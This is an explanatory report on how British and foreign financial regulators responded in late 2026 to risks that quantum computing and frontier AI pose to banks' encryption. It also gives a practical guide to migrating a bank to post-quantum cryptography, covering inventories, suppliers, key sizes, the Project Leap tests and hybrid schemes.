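Recommendations have no such limit, and the FPC has made them on computer security before. In June 2013 it recommended that the Treasury and the regulators work with the core of the financial system on a programme to improve and test its resilience to cyber attack. The Bank launched CBEST the following year. In 2015 the FPC recommended that the regulators get the core firms to complete the tests and adopt plans based on the results. Such recommendations give a regulator a task and require it to report back. In November 2026 the FPC addressed the firms instead, and no regulator had to report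 on whether they acted on what it said.

The practices on software flaws that the regulators had published a few days earlier were also non-binding. The November report did, however, start a formal process on bank capital. Financial News reports that the PRA will consult on lower capital requirements for lending within the UK. Banks will have to meet the new requirements once the PRA has adopted them.

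In practice a large bank would be unwise to ignore the FPC, partly because its members include the heads of the regulators that supervise the bank. In the United States, as the Bank of England explained in an early article on macroprudential policy, one body identifies risks to the system and another, the Federal Reserve Board, sets tougher standards for the largest firms. In Britain the same people do much of both, since Bailey chairs the FPC and the committee that runs the PRA, and the chief executives of the PRA and the FCA are also FPC members.

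Those regulators can also use their existing rules on keeping important services running, although these rules don't mention cryptography. Since March 2022 the PRA has required banks to identify their important services, such as making payments, and to decide how much disruption to each one would be intolerable. Since March 2025 banks have had to be able to stay within those limits in a severe but plausible scenario. Suppose a bank sets a limit of one day without payments. A supervisor can ask how it would manage if the scheme that signs its payment messages became unsafe overnight. If replacing the scheme would take eight months and the bank has no other way to make payments, it may be in breach of the rules.

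The supervisor can insist only if the scenario is plausible. After the FPC called cryptography a priority, it was harder for a bank to argue that a sudden failure of RSA was far-fetched than it would have been a year earlier. This may be the statement's most useful effect for supervisors.

Regulators can penalise a bank for a failed technology change under general rules, as the TSB case shows. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, which immediately began to fail. Many customers couldn't get into their accounts, and TSB did not return to normal until December. No rule specified how banks should change platforms, but the FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022 for failures in managing its operational risks and its supplier. The following year the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that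 TSB supervised the supplier properly.

TSB's failure also shows the danger of haste. The bank made a large technical change before it was ready, and replacing cryptography requires many such changes. The PRA could take action against a bank that neglects the FPC's request, but also against one that rushes the work and locks out its customers.

If the PRA decides it needs a specific rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consult on it, which takes months. Parliament has allowed it to skip the consultation if the delay would harm the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises.

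## What did British regulators ask of banks in December 2026?

In early December, British regulators added two requests to the one the FPC had made in November. On 1 December, the head of the PRA urged banks and insurers to plan for weaknesses in their cryptography. The next day, according to Reuters, the Bank of England told lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Neither request came with a new deadline.

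### Braddick's evidence to Parliament

Katharine Braddick is chief executive of the PRA and a deputy governor of the Bank. MPs on the Treasury Committee, which scrutinises both bodies, questioned her in April about her appointment (*Oral evidence*, 2026). On 1 December she told the committee that regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research and what it could mean for financial firms, Business Quarter reported. On 3 December the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN used stronger language, describing her as very worried about the cryptography that protects the global financial system. Both accounts paraphrase her, one in another language, so it's hard to know how strongly she spoke.

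Anthropic had just published four papers, including one on its quantum attack on lattice problems. On the day Braddick spoke, the NCSC concluded that this work posed no practical threat to the standard post-quantum schemes, because an attack would need so much computing power. Her concern is compatible with that conclusion, because the NCSC was assessing published research, while a bank supervisor also has to worry about future research.

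According to Martin, the separate discovery that Ollie Whitehouse confirmed two days later had reached the NCSC from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery. Nobody has said publicly whether Braddick knew of it, and the published papers and the rumours gave her enough reason for concern without it, so her evidence was not necessarily a hint about the discovery.

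### AI as a source of risk

According to CFi.CN, Braddick said people had mainly expected the danger to come from quantum computers, but frontier AI now seemed to be a new source of it. If she is right, banks may get less warning.

The threats from AI and quantum computing can overlap, though, because AI can find attacks that need a quantum computer to run. If an AI model finds a better method for quantum computers, as Anthropic's did, banks still have time until somebody builds a suitable machine, but they might be wrong about how powerful it has to be or which schemes it could break.

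CFi.CN also cites unnamed experts who said that AI could help attackers find mistakes in how a bank uses its cryptography, such as outdated software or badly managed keys, even if RSA itself remains secure. Such mistakes can be common. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues scanned the internet and could obtain the private keys of about one in 200 of the secure web servers they reached. Many of the devices had generated their keys with poor random numbers, which is a fault in how RSA was used rather than in its mathematics.

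Post-quantum cryptography would not fix that problem, because a bank can mishandle a new key as easily as an old one. Business Quarter links Braddick's remarks to cryptographic research, so she probably had the mathematics of encryption in mind. A bank that took her warning seriously would still want to check for the simpler mistakes, since criminals can exploit those without a mathematical discovery.

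### The request for contingency plans

Business Quarter reports that banks and insurers should have contingency plans for potential weaknesses in their cryptography. Such a plan covers how a firm would keep its services running if a cryptographic scheme became unsafe before the firm had replaced it.

Suppose a bank plans to replace the signatures on its payment messages in 2030, but someone breaks the signature scheme in March 2028. Even a good migration plan won't help staff decide whether to send payments the next morning. They need to know who can suspend the service, which other method they can use, and whether the receiving banks will accept it.

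Unlike another call for speed, the request for a fallback probably shows that the regulators are allowing for the possibility that a bank won't finish its migration before its encryption can be broken. If the only threat is a quantum computer in the mid-2030s, a bank can reasonably hope to finish in time.

But supervisors also ask for plans for things they don't expect to happen. In October 2020, when the Bank's interest rate was 0.1%, Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, gave banks a month to tell him whether their systems could handle a zero or negative rate. In February 2021 the Bank's rate-setting committee wanted banks to start preparing, but insisted that it was not signalling a negative rate. The rate never fell below 0.1%. So Braddick's request for contingency plans is weak evidence that she expected a break in cryptography.

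Woods's letter was a more formal request, with specific questions and a date for replies. The accounts of Braddick's evidence mention no questions for firms to answer, no date, and no standard for judging whether a plan is good enough. On those accounts, a bank could say it had done what she asked whether it wrote a two-page memo or ran a full rehearsal.

She addressed a wider group than the FPC, whose November request was for systemically important firms. The PRA supervises more than a thousand firms, many of them small. A contingency plan may be more useful to a small bank than an early migration, because the bank often can't replace its cryptography until its software supplier does. But it can decide in advance how to serve customers if the supplier has to switch something off.

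Most insurers can cope with a day without making payments better than a bank can, but a life insurer may keep a customer's medical history for fifty years, which makes "harvest now, decrypt later" a bigger worry. Insurers can reduce that risk only by migrating earlier, not by planning how to keep services running.

### The first meeting of the Systemic Resilience Council

Braddick also told MPs that the Bank's new Systemic Resilience Council would meet for the first time the next day. Business Quarter describes the council's members in general terms, without naming any person or firm.

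Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) describes the council's purpose as coordinating responses to risks that affect the whole financial system. Cryptography is one of those risks.

A council that includes the large banks and the infrastructure providers could, for example, coordinate requests to shared suppliers. If ten banks each ask the same supplier for an upgrade, the supplier might get ten different dates and ten different lists of priorities. The council could agree on a single list, and it might find out early that the supplier can't meet the date.

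Banks also have other plans competing for the same money and staff. The November Financial Stability Report placed the cryptographic work alongside investment in AI, in tokenisation (recording assets such as bonds as digital tokens on a shared ledger), and in keeping critical services running through severe disruption. Whitehouse has stressed that firms need to include the cost of migration in their business plans. Most of Britain's largest banks end their financial year in December, so a request made on 2 December comes late for the 2027 budget.

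Everything publicly known about the council's discussion of cryptography comes from the Reuters report two days later. According to Martin, the NSA issued its warning about encryption on the day the council met. None of the accounts shows whether the members knew about the warning or discussed it.

### What Reuters reported

Reuters reported on Friday 4 December that the Bank had told lenders at Wednesday's meeting to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. The report relies on two people briefed on the discussions, who may not have attended the meeting and could both have heard the same summary from the same colleague. Readers can't judge how much they knew or what they wanted the public to think.

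News accounts differ on how urgent the Bank of England's request was. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) uses the phrase "as soon as possible", and Business Quarter uses nearly the same words. The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) reports that the Bank pressed lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography "immediately". No large bank could do that, because it would first have to find all its old cryptography and coordinate the change with everyone it connects to. "As soon as possible" is more plausible, and two of the three accounts support it.

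The gist of the Reuters report is believable because it matches what the Bank said at the industry roundtable that Clancy had covered. Business Quarter adds that the FPC had already indicated that systemically important firms should try to move faster than the NCSC's general roadmap. The Bank had therefore been asking the largest firms to hurry before the council met, so the Reuters report could be true without any sudden change of policy.

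The News International also lists who would be expected to take part in the migration: retail and wholesale lenders, the infrastructure that financial markets share, and essential suppliers such as cloud companies. The Bank did not necessarily give instructions to all of them on Wednesday.

According to the Reuters report, the reason for the hurry is the threat from quantum computers, which advances by AI companies have brought closer. Braddick had spoken of AI itself as a new source of danger. The difference may come from the reporting, or the Bank's officials may have several dangers in mind. The report doesn't make clear whether the Bank fears an attack that works on ordinary computers.

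### The requests side by side

The table includes the NCSC's advice from the same week, because its dates are the only specific ones that banks have.

| Date | Speaker | Request | Firms addressed | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November | FPC | Prioritise replacing cryptography | Systemically important firms | Published text | No new date, but faster than the general roadmap |
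| Reported 30 November | Bank of England, at a roundtable | Move quickly on cryptography | Firms at the roundtable | Press report by Clancy | None reported |
| 1 December | Katharine Braddick, PRA | Prepare contingency plans | Banks and insurers | Testimony, as reported in the press | None reported |
| 2 December | NCSC | Prioritise migration | Organisations with valuable information, critical infrastructure or complex technology | Published guidance | January 2031, unchanged |
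| 2 December | Bank of England, at the council | Adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible | Lenders | Unnamed sources, through Reuters | None reported |

The most urgent wording has the weakest sourcing, because it comes from a newspaper account of a private meeting. A bank's board could quote the FPC's text or the NCSC's guidance when approving a budget, but it would have trouble justifying a large expense with a press report. Staff from the banks represented at the council heard the Bank directly, but smaller lenders that weren't there have to rely on the press or ask their supervisors.

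### No new deadline or rule

The NCSC did not change its migration dates that week. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that it advised organisations to keep migrating on the existing timelines. A bank that heard this on Tuesday and "as soon as possible" on Wednesday might not have known which advice to follow.

I think the two fit together better than they seem to.

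The NCSC wrote its roadmap for every kind of organisation, and a bank that handles a large share of the country's payments has reason to go faster than most. The advice to continue also addressed a worry that, after Anthropic's paper, some firms might put off adopting the new schemes until cryptographers were surer of them, and keep using RSA and elliptic curves in the meantime.

Even on the existing dates, a bank that finishes its plan at the end of 2028 has only 24 months to do its highest-priority work before the NCSC's January 2031 target. Business Quarter gives the end of 2031 for priority systems, which would allow 36 months, but a large bank would be safer planning for the earlier date.

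Business Quarter reported that no replacement timetable or revised statutory deadline was public as of 5 December. It mentioned no PRA letter to firms, consultation or FCA statement that would formalise the week's requests. The PRA has usually written to banks each January about its priorities for the year, and it could use the next letter to put Braddick's request in writing.

On 4 December the chair of Parliament's technology committee called for urgent regulation in response to the warnings about AI and encryption, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026). A committee chair can press ministers but can't make rules. The PRA could use its existing powers to require banks to prepare contingency plans, but rules on how AI companies handle the weaknesses they discover would probably need new legislation.

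## What have central banks and supervisors in other countries said?

In 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and a group of G7 experts warned banks about technology, as did supervisors in Switzerland, Hong Kong and the euro area. They were mostly worried about quantum computers, or about criminals using AI to break into banks' systems. One FSB official came closer to the concern British regulators had raised that week, and admitted that regulators didn't yet have the tools to deal with it.

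### The FSB's missing tools

Martin Moloney is deputy secretary general of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Andrew Bailey chairs. On 3 December he told a Financial Times banking summit in London that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to". He was talking about the tools regulators need to protect banks as hacking and decryption advance, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*. Reuters called his remarks some of the bluntest yet from a financial watchdog.

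Moloney said the difficulty is partly that governments treat threats such as quantum-powered decryption as a national security issue and may disagree about what to do. The FSB normally has its members compare what they know, agree a common approach and check each other's progress. That suits a subject like bank capital, where most of the figures are public.

The people who know most about a weakness in encryption may work for intelligence agencies. An agency that can use the weakness to read other countries' messages may not want everyone to fix it. The discovery that Ollie Whitehouse confirmed that day had reached Britain through classified channels. The FSB's members include China as well as Britain and the United States, so it seems unlikely to share the details among them.

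Moloney also said that requiring banks to hold more capital was not necessarily the right way to make them resilient to cyberattacks. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Suppose a bank has lent £100, using £90 from depositors and £10 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay £6, the shareholders lose £6, but the bank can still repay every depositor. With £15 from shareholders, it could survive a larger loss.

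Reuters reports that remark as a comment on cyberattacks in general, but it applies at least as well to decryption. Extra capital would not stop somebody from decrypting a bank's customer records, or make the records secret again. If an attacker could forge payment instructions, the capital would help the bank refund its customers, but staff still couldn't tell which later instructions were genuine.

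Moloney expected national cybersecurity centres to play an important role, and he wanted bodies like the FSB to coordinate more closely on what they tell firms. Britain already divides the work between the NCSC and the PRA in roughly this way. Reuters does not report that he proposed a rule or a date, or that he asked banks to do anything specific.

### Swiss firms without a plan

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, also told financial institutions on 3 December to address the risks early and "plan the migration to quantum-safe encryption in advance". FINMA supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, and is separate from Switzerland's central bank, the Swiss National Bank.

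Reuters says FINMA cited a survey that found a lack of action plans and concrete strategies. This was probably the survey FINMA published on 9 July, for which it questioned 60 institutions between November 2025 and January 2026 (FINMA, 2026). The institutions knew about the danger from quantum computers, but most had no clear roadmap for replacing their cryptography.

*FINMA guidance warns Swiss financial institutions should prepare for post-quantum cyber risks*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that 72% of the 60 institutions surveyed (about 43) had neither planned nor carried out any measures. The executives or the board had taken a strategic decision at 28% (about 17). About 12 institutions had a project under way, and only about five had a concrete roadmap.

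Yet about two-thirds of the firms in the sample expected quantum computers to create a direct risk for them within seven years, or by about 2033. A similar share expected that by 2036 a quantum computer could break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a common size, within a day. If 40 firms expected a direct risk within seven years and 43 had no measures planned, at least 23 firms, more than a third of the sample, were in both groups.

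Some of them may have had a reasonable excuse. The sample included insurers and fund managers as well as banks and market infrastructure, and a small fund manager may have been waiting for its suppliers. With only 60 firms in the survey, each one accounts for nearly two percentage points. The answers were about a year old by December 2026, and some firms may have started work since.

In July, FINMA recommended that firms prepare a roadmap by mid-2027, about 18 months before the planning period in the NCSC's timetable ends. It wanted each firm's governing body to approve a strategy, with an implementation plan that sets milestones and target dates. It did not require an immediate full migration.

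The guidance has more force than a simple recommendation because FINMA considers that its existing rules on governance and risk management already cover this risk. It said many institutions needed to act to keep meeting its requirements on operational risk and resilience. A Swiss bank with no plan could therefore breach rules that don't mention quantum computers, as a British bank could.

FINMA's December statement, as Reuters reports it, repeats the July advice. It may have been a response to that week's news about AI and encryption, but FINMA had also published its annual review of risks the day before, which gave it another reason to discuss the subject.

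### Hong Kong's readiness score

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which acts as the territory's central bank and supervises its banks, launched its Quantum Preparedness Index on 27 July, the day before Anthropic published its first two results on breaking cryptography. The index is meant to measure how prepared banks are for quantum threats. The banking sector scored 2.3 out of 10, according to *Hong Kong banks just starting to prepare for quantum threats* (Ye, 2026). The HKMA wants the score to reach 10 by 2030.

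The score comes from a survey of banks earlier in 2026. The HKMA assessed them in four categories: awareness, planning, pilot projects and operational readiness. A bank might show awareness by discussing the subject at board level, and planning by writing a roadmap. Testing post-quantum cryptography on one internal connection could count as a pilot project. Operational readiness would presumably mean being able to run real services on post-quantum cryptography.

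Ye does not report how much each category counts or how the HKMA combines the banks' results. The survey found that 32% of banks had taken no steps. If those banks scored zero and the sector's score of 2.3 is a simple average, the other 68% would have to average about 3.4, so even the banks that had started would be mostly at an early stage. That estimate would change if the HKMA gives large banks more weight.

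About half of the Hong Kong banks said they had no formal roadmap. This isn't directly comparable with the Swiss result, where only 8% had a concrete one, because Hong Kong surveyed only banks, while the Swiss sample also included insurers and fund managers. A "formal" roadmap may also be less detailed than a "concrete" one. About a third of the Hong Kong banks were exploring or testing quantum-related applications, which may mean using quantum computers rather than protecting against them.

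The sector has to gain about 1.7 points a year to get from 2.3 to 10 by the end of 2030. The early points are probably the easiest, since a board can discuss quantum computers in an afternoon, but changing a payment system may take years.

Hong Kong's target is also more ambitious than Britain's, which gives organisations until 2035 to finish all but their highest-priority work. HSBC and Standard Chartered have their headquarters in London and do much of their business in Hong Kong. If they aim to meet the HKMA's target, they may have to upgrade any systems they use in both cities well before 2035.

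### Coordinating across borders

Different national timetables complicate international payments. A British bank sending dollars to Japan may need to go through an American bank, so three countries' timetables can affect a single payment.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a coordinated roadmap for the transition to post quantum cryptography*, published on 13 January 2026, encourages a common approach. The group also wants firms to develop cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one scheme with another without redesigning the system around it. That would be useful whatever breaks the old scheme, but the summary published with the roadmap mentions only quantum computers as the danger (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026).

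The roadmap has no legal force, and the group wrote that it "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". A bank could use it to decide what to do first, but a supervisor would need another basis for ordering a bank to act.

Some supervisors had raised the subject years earlier. In February 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, advised firms to keep an inventory of their cryptography and work out which systems to move to new encryption first. It too was concerned about quantum computers.

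### Hackers with better tools

Other warnings were about AI-assisted hacking. In his August letter to the G20, Bailey called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). He wanted firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once or spreads through technology they share.

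A sudden break in RSA would fit that description, since nearly every bank would have the same problem on the same day. A firm that had done what Bailey asked might therefore be better prepared for such a break, even though he was writing about hacking.

FINMA's annual Risk Monitor, published on 2 December, also focuses mainly on hacking when it discusses AI and security. Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that FINMA had already seen frontier models find flaws in financial firms' systems much faster than before, so firms needed far more patches and had less time to react to an attack.

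FINMA's chief executive, Stefan Walter, said rapid progress in frontier AI and quantum computing was creating new vulnerabilities and putting existing defences under heavy pressure, according to Netzwoche's *Finma rechnet mit steigenden Cyberrisiken für den Finanzsektor* (2026). That could include AI finding weaknesses in encryption, but he didn't say so in the reported remarks.

Reports of fully or partly successful attacks on Swiss firms fell slightly from the previous year, though FINMA still considers the number high. The fall is only mildly reassuring, because firms can't report attacks they haven't noticed. In several cases, a firm learned of an attack only when a customer or business partner pointed it out.

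### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area and directly supervises its largest banks. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), its November report on threats to the financial system, ranks AI companies' high valuations, government finances and geoeconomic tensions highest. In the foreword, Vice-President Boris Vujčić also warns that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers are adding to operational risk.

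Neither the foreword nor the table of contents mentions cryptography or quantum computers. The subject is most likely to come up in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, a 14-page special feature on AI and cybersecurity (Wendelborn, 2026). The ECB dated the feature 16 November, four days before Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis and 12 days before the Guardian's story, so it can't be a response to either.

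On 20 November, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that ECB supervisors' latest review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. ICT (information and communication technology) covers much more than encryption, and the figures don't show how many banks use outdated cryptography.

The poor scores are probably more informative than the 92%, because a thorough inspector can find something wrong at almost any large bank. They are also a bad sign for migration, since a bank that struggles to keep track of its ordinary software will probably have trouble finding all its cryptography.

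The ECB also uses this annual review to set extra capital requirements for individual banks, and poor risk management can raise a bank's requirement. Moloney doubted that capital was the right tool for making banks resilient to cyberattacks, but a higher requirement can still work as a penalty. A bank may fix its systems sooner if neglecting them costs its shareholders money.

Since January 2025, rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act have required banks to have a policy for changing their cryptography when developments in cryptanalysis make it necessary. A bank that can't make the change has to monitor the risk and find other ways to reduce it. The rules apply whether the development comes from a quantum computer, an AI model or a human mathematician. If somebody published a serious attack on RSA, the ECB could question banks about it without waiting for new legislation.

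### Few warnings about AI and mathematics

The table sorts these statements by the main danger each one describes.

| Danger | Statements |
|---|---|
| AI results in mathematics | Possibly Moloney's, 3 December |
| Quantum computers | Monetary Authority of Singapore, February 2024; G7 Cyber Expert Group, January 2026; FINMA, July and 3 December; HKMA, July |
| Hacking with AI | Bailey's letter for the FSB, August; ECB review, November; FINMA's Risk Monitor, 2 December, which also mentions quantum computing |

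The ECB's supervisory findings aren't in the table because they concern weaknesses in banks' technology rather than one particular danger.

Even Moloney's place in the first row is uncertain. He spoke of rapid developments in decryption in the same week that US officials linked advances in AI to weaknesses in encryption, so he may well have had those advances in mind. But Reuters specifically connects his remarks only with decryption by quantum computers. Katharine Braddick's evidence to the British Parliament two days earlier is a clearer example of a financial supervisor worrying about AI and cryptography.

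The foreign warnings add little support to the claim that AI companies have found a way to break banks' encryption, because most came before the Guardian's story and the later ones may be reactions to the same American announcement. They are better evidence that banks were unprepared, since both the Swiss and Hong Kong surveys found that many firms had no roadmap.

On 2 December the Swiss Federal Office for Cybersecurity published a review of AI and cryptography, according to Netzwoche's *KI fordert die Kryptologie heraus* (2026). The review covered how AI can both improve and attack cryptographic methods. The office does not supervise banks, but as a national cybersecurity agency it is the kind of body that Moloney expected financial regulators to rely on.

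## What must a bank do to replace its cryptography?

A bank has to find everywhere it uses public-key cryptography, rank those uses by how much harm a failure would cause, and press its suppliers for upgrades. Then it tests the new schemes, runs them alongside the old ones, switches over and retires the old keys. This takes years, mostly because other organisations own much of what has to change. The bank also needs a plan in case a scheme fails before it finishes the work.

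### Finding and ranking every use

The search should produce an inventory that records the scheme, key length, expiry date and person responsible for each use of cryptography. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing security information, puts an inventory first among its principles, according to American Banker's *FS-ISAC*. The group wants institutions to note where their systems store keys and how long each key lasts.

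Staff can look for cryptography by scanning network traffic, searching the bank's own code and questioning suppliers, but each method misses things. A network scan run in May won't find a key that signs one file every December, and a bank usually can't read the code of software it has bought. In December 2018 about 32 million O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day. Ericsson, which supplied the network equipment, traced the fault mainly to an expired certificate inside its software. A product a bank bought ten years ago can also contain a certificate the bank doesn't know about.

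Next, the bank ranks its uses of cryptography to decide which to replace first. Europol, the EU's police agency, suggests judging each use by how long the data stays sensitive, how easily an attacker could reach it, and how badly a compromise would hurt the business. The bank then considers how long each change would take, given the cost and whether products are available.

This method works well for "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, but it could lead a bank to rank signatures too low. A payment instruction is out of date within a day, so it scores low on how long the data stays sensitive, even though a forged one could empty an account. A bank worried about a sudden break in its cryptography should give much more weight to the harm an attack could do.

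### Suppliers, networks and other banks

The bank then asks each supplier which version of its product will support the new schemes, when that version will be available, and whether it will run on the bank's existing equipment. The bank wants a list of dates, preferably written into contracts. One supplier's date often depends on another's, because a software company may be waiting for a hardware maker that is itself waiting for certification.

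Much of this hardware consists of hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant computers that store private keys and create signatures without releasing the keys. Some HSMs can support new cryptographic schemes after a software update, while others need replacing. Cloud companies run many of the HSMs that banks use, so a bank may not know which models it uses.

Payment networks decide which signatures they accept, and card schemes such as Visa and Mastercard decide what a card and a shop's terminal send each other. If a bank started signing its payments with ML-DSA tomorrow, the network would reject all of them. Meghji (2026) argues in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* that SWIFT and foreign supervisors, rather than Washington, are setting the hardest deadline for American banks.

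Banks also share suppliers, so one late supplier can hold up several financial businesses at once, Business Quarter notes. Forums for dealing with this already exist. GFMA (2025), a trade association for global financial markets, lists the Bank of England's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group among the bodies working on the transition. Quinn (2026) reports in *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul* that the Systemic Resilience Council's first meeting included the Treasury, the NCSC, UK Finance and senior bankers.

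### Bigger keys and signatures

The new schemes need far more space than the old ones. The table gives raw sizes in bytes. The post-quantum figures come from the standards NIST issued in 2024.

| Scheme | Use | Public key | Signature, or reply in key agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048-bit | Signatures | 256 | 256 |
| RSA, 3,072-bit | Signatures | 384 | 384 |
| Elliptic curve, P-256 | Signatures | 64 | 64 |
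| Elliptic curve, X25519 | Key agreement | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signatures | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signatures | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Signatures | 32 | 7,856 |

The schemes in the table differ in strength, so the ratios are only a rough guide. The NCSC recommends ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 for most purposes.

Key agreement is the easier change. Post-quantum key agreement adds about 1,200 bytes to a browser's opening message to a bank's website, which usually pushes the message from one network packet into two. When Google turned it on by default in Chrome in 2024, some connections failed because equipment along the way expected the whole message in one packet.

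Signatures take up more room because a single connection uses several. In a simple case, a website sends two public keys and three signatures to prove its identity. Together these take 320 bytes with P-256 and 13,831 bytes with ML-DSA-65. Customers on a good connection would barely notice the difference.

Payment messages are text, so the sender has to convert the signature into characters. An RSA signature of 256 bytes becomes 344 characters, and an ML-DSA-65 signature becomes 4,412. For a bank that sends five million signed messages a day, the difference adds about 20 gigabytes a day, which is not much for a bank to store. But older programs can fail if they set aside a fixed space for the signature. A program written in 2009 to allow 512 characters, for example, will cut off the new signature or reject the message until somebody finds and rewrites the program.

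Small devices are the hardest to change. The chip in a payment card typically sends at most 256 bytes at a time, and the standard for chip cards limits RSA signatures to 248 bytes so that they fit. Even the smaller ML-DSA-44 signature would take ten exchanges while the customer waits. An HSM also needs more memory, since an ML-DSA-65 private key is 4,032 bytes. However, the device can store a 32-byte seed instead and rebuild the key from it each time.

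### What the Project Leap tests found

The best public evidence on payment systems comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. In 2023 its first Project Leap test protected payment messages sent between the Bank of France and Germany's Bundesbank. The BIS paper *Project Leap* (2025) describes the second test, which put post-quantum signatures into T2, the system that settles large euro payments. The Bank of Italy and two network providers, SWIFT and Nexi-Colt, joined the original two central banks for that test.

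The team tested liquidity transfers, in which banks move their own money between accounts, on a test copy of T2. Normally the sender signs the header of each message with RSA. The team replaced that signature with one from CRYSTALS-Dilithium, the forerunner of ML-DSA, and wrote new software to check it. The central banks sent individual messages, a batch of 50, and messages signed with the wrong key.

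T2 accepted the valid signatures and rejected the invalid ones. Each participant used a different cryptographic library, and BIS was surprised by how easily the libraries worked together. It was less satisfied with the speed. Checking a Dilithium signature took 209.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 28.1 for RSA. BIS describes the gap as at least an order of magnitude, but its averages give a factor of about 7.5. A program that checks messages one at a time would process about 36 a second with RSA and fewer than five with Dilithium.

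The delay is probably less serious than it sounds. Dilithium's designers reported in 2021 that checking a signature takes roughly half a million processor cycles in plain code, or about a fifth of a millisecond on an ordinary computer. So nearly all of the 209.9 milliseconds must have gone on something else, most likely the new software around the calculation. BIS, however, attributes the delay to the complexity of the algorithms. If the software is the cause, engineers can probably remove most of the delay without buying much hardware.

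The test also left out several things a bank would have to do:

- The team kept the private keys in ordinary files instead of HSMs, so the results don't show how fast an HSM would sign.
- No payment settled, because T2's records held no certificate for the new keys.
- Dilithium differs slightly from the final standard, and the two can't check each other's signatures.
- The network's own signature on the outside of each message was still RSA, as were all of T2's replies.

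The project had also planned to test old and new signatures together, but T2's checking software accepts only one scheme for the header, and BIS concluded that changing this would take substantial work. The team had to work around a clash between a supplier's software and T2's version of Java. A bank with hundreds of systems can expect many small problems like this.

A bank can test its website much sooner. LGT, a private bank from Liechtenstein, piloted hybrid key exchange on its live online banking service without disrupting customers, according to *LGT advances post-quantum migration with banking pilot* (Gayton, 2026). Hybrid key exchange combines an old scheme and a new one.

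### Old and new schemes together

In hybrid key agreement, the browser and the server run both an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, then combine the two resulting secrets into one key. An attacker needs both secrets to get the key, so the connection stays private if either a quantum computer breaks the elliptic-curve exchange or someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM. Such a flaw seems less remote since Anthropic's work on lattices.

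Signatures can work the same way, but only if the receiver requires both to be valid. If the receiver accepts either one, an attacker can forge whichever is weaker.

BIS notes that European cyber agencies recommend hybrids as an interim measure. The NCSC is less keen on them, because they add complexity and the bank must later migrate again to remove the older algorithm. For key agreement the extra overhead is small, since the elliptic-curve part adds only 32 bytes each way.

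"Running both schemes" can also mean that a server offers the new scheme but still accepts the old one from customers with old phones. A bank needs this during the changeover, but it protects only the customers who use the new scheme. The usual mistake is to keep accepting the old scheme indefinitely because everything appears to work.

To complete the switch, the bank must refuse connections that use the old scheme. It can start with a small share of connections and check for failures, while keeping the ability to reverse the change. It will almost certainly cut off someone it had forgotten, such as a pension fund that uploads one file a month. TSB's failed move to a new IT platform in 2018 shows the risk of switching everything in one weekend.

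The last step is to revoke the old certificates, destroy the private keys and record both actions. The bank must keep any keys it needs to read old backups until it has re-encrypted those backups. It may also have to prove in 2045 that a customer signed a mortgage in 2025, so it should add a new signature and a trusted timestamp to its archive while the old signature scheme is still secure.

Payment companies have a poor record of replacing cryptography on time. From January 2016, industry rules barred certificate authorities from issuing web certificates that relied on SHA-1, an ageing hash function. In February the payment processor Worldpay asked for an exception because more than 10,000 of its terminals couldn't use the replacement. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, agreed. The industry had known the date for more than a year, and the change was much simpler than replacing a bank's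 cryptography.

### What one bank could move in a year

A hypothetical British bank starts work in January 2027 and finds 300 systems that use public-key cryptography. All the numbers in this example are made up, but the pattern is realistic.

| Systems (invented figures) | Number | Who else has to change | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key agreement for the website and app | 20 | Cloud provider | 4 |
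| Links between the bank's newer servers | 120 | Nobody | 10 |
| Software from suppliers | 95 | The suppliers | 24 |
| Old systems that hold the accounts | 30 | Nobody, but few staff understand the code | 30 |
| Payment signing | 15 | Payment networks, other banks, HSM makers | 33 |
| Cards and cash machines | 20 | Card schemes, chip and machine makers | 60 |

The number of systems a bank has moved is a bad measure of its safety. By the end of 2027 the bank has moved 140 systems, or 47% of the total, but not the 15 that sign its payments. Anyone who could forge RSA signatures could still forge those payments.

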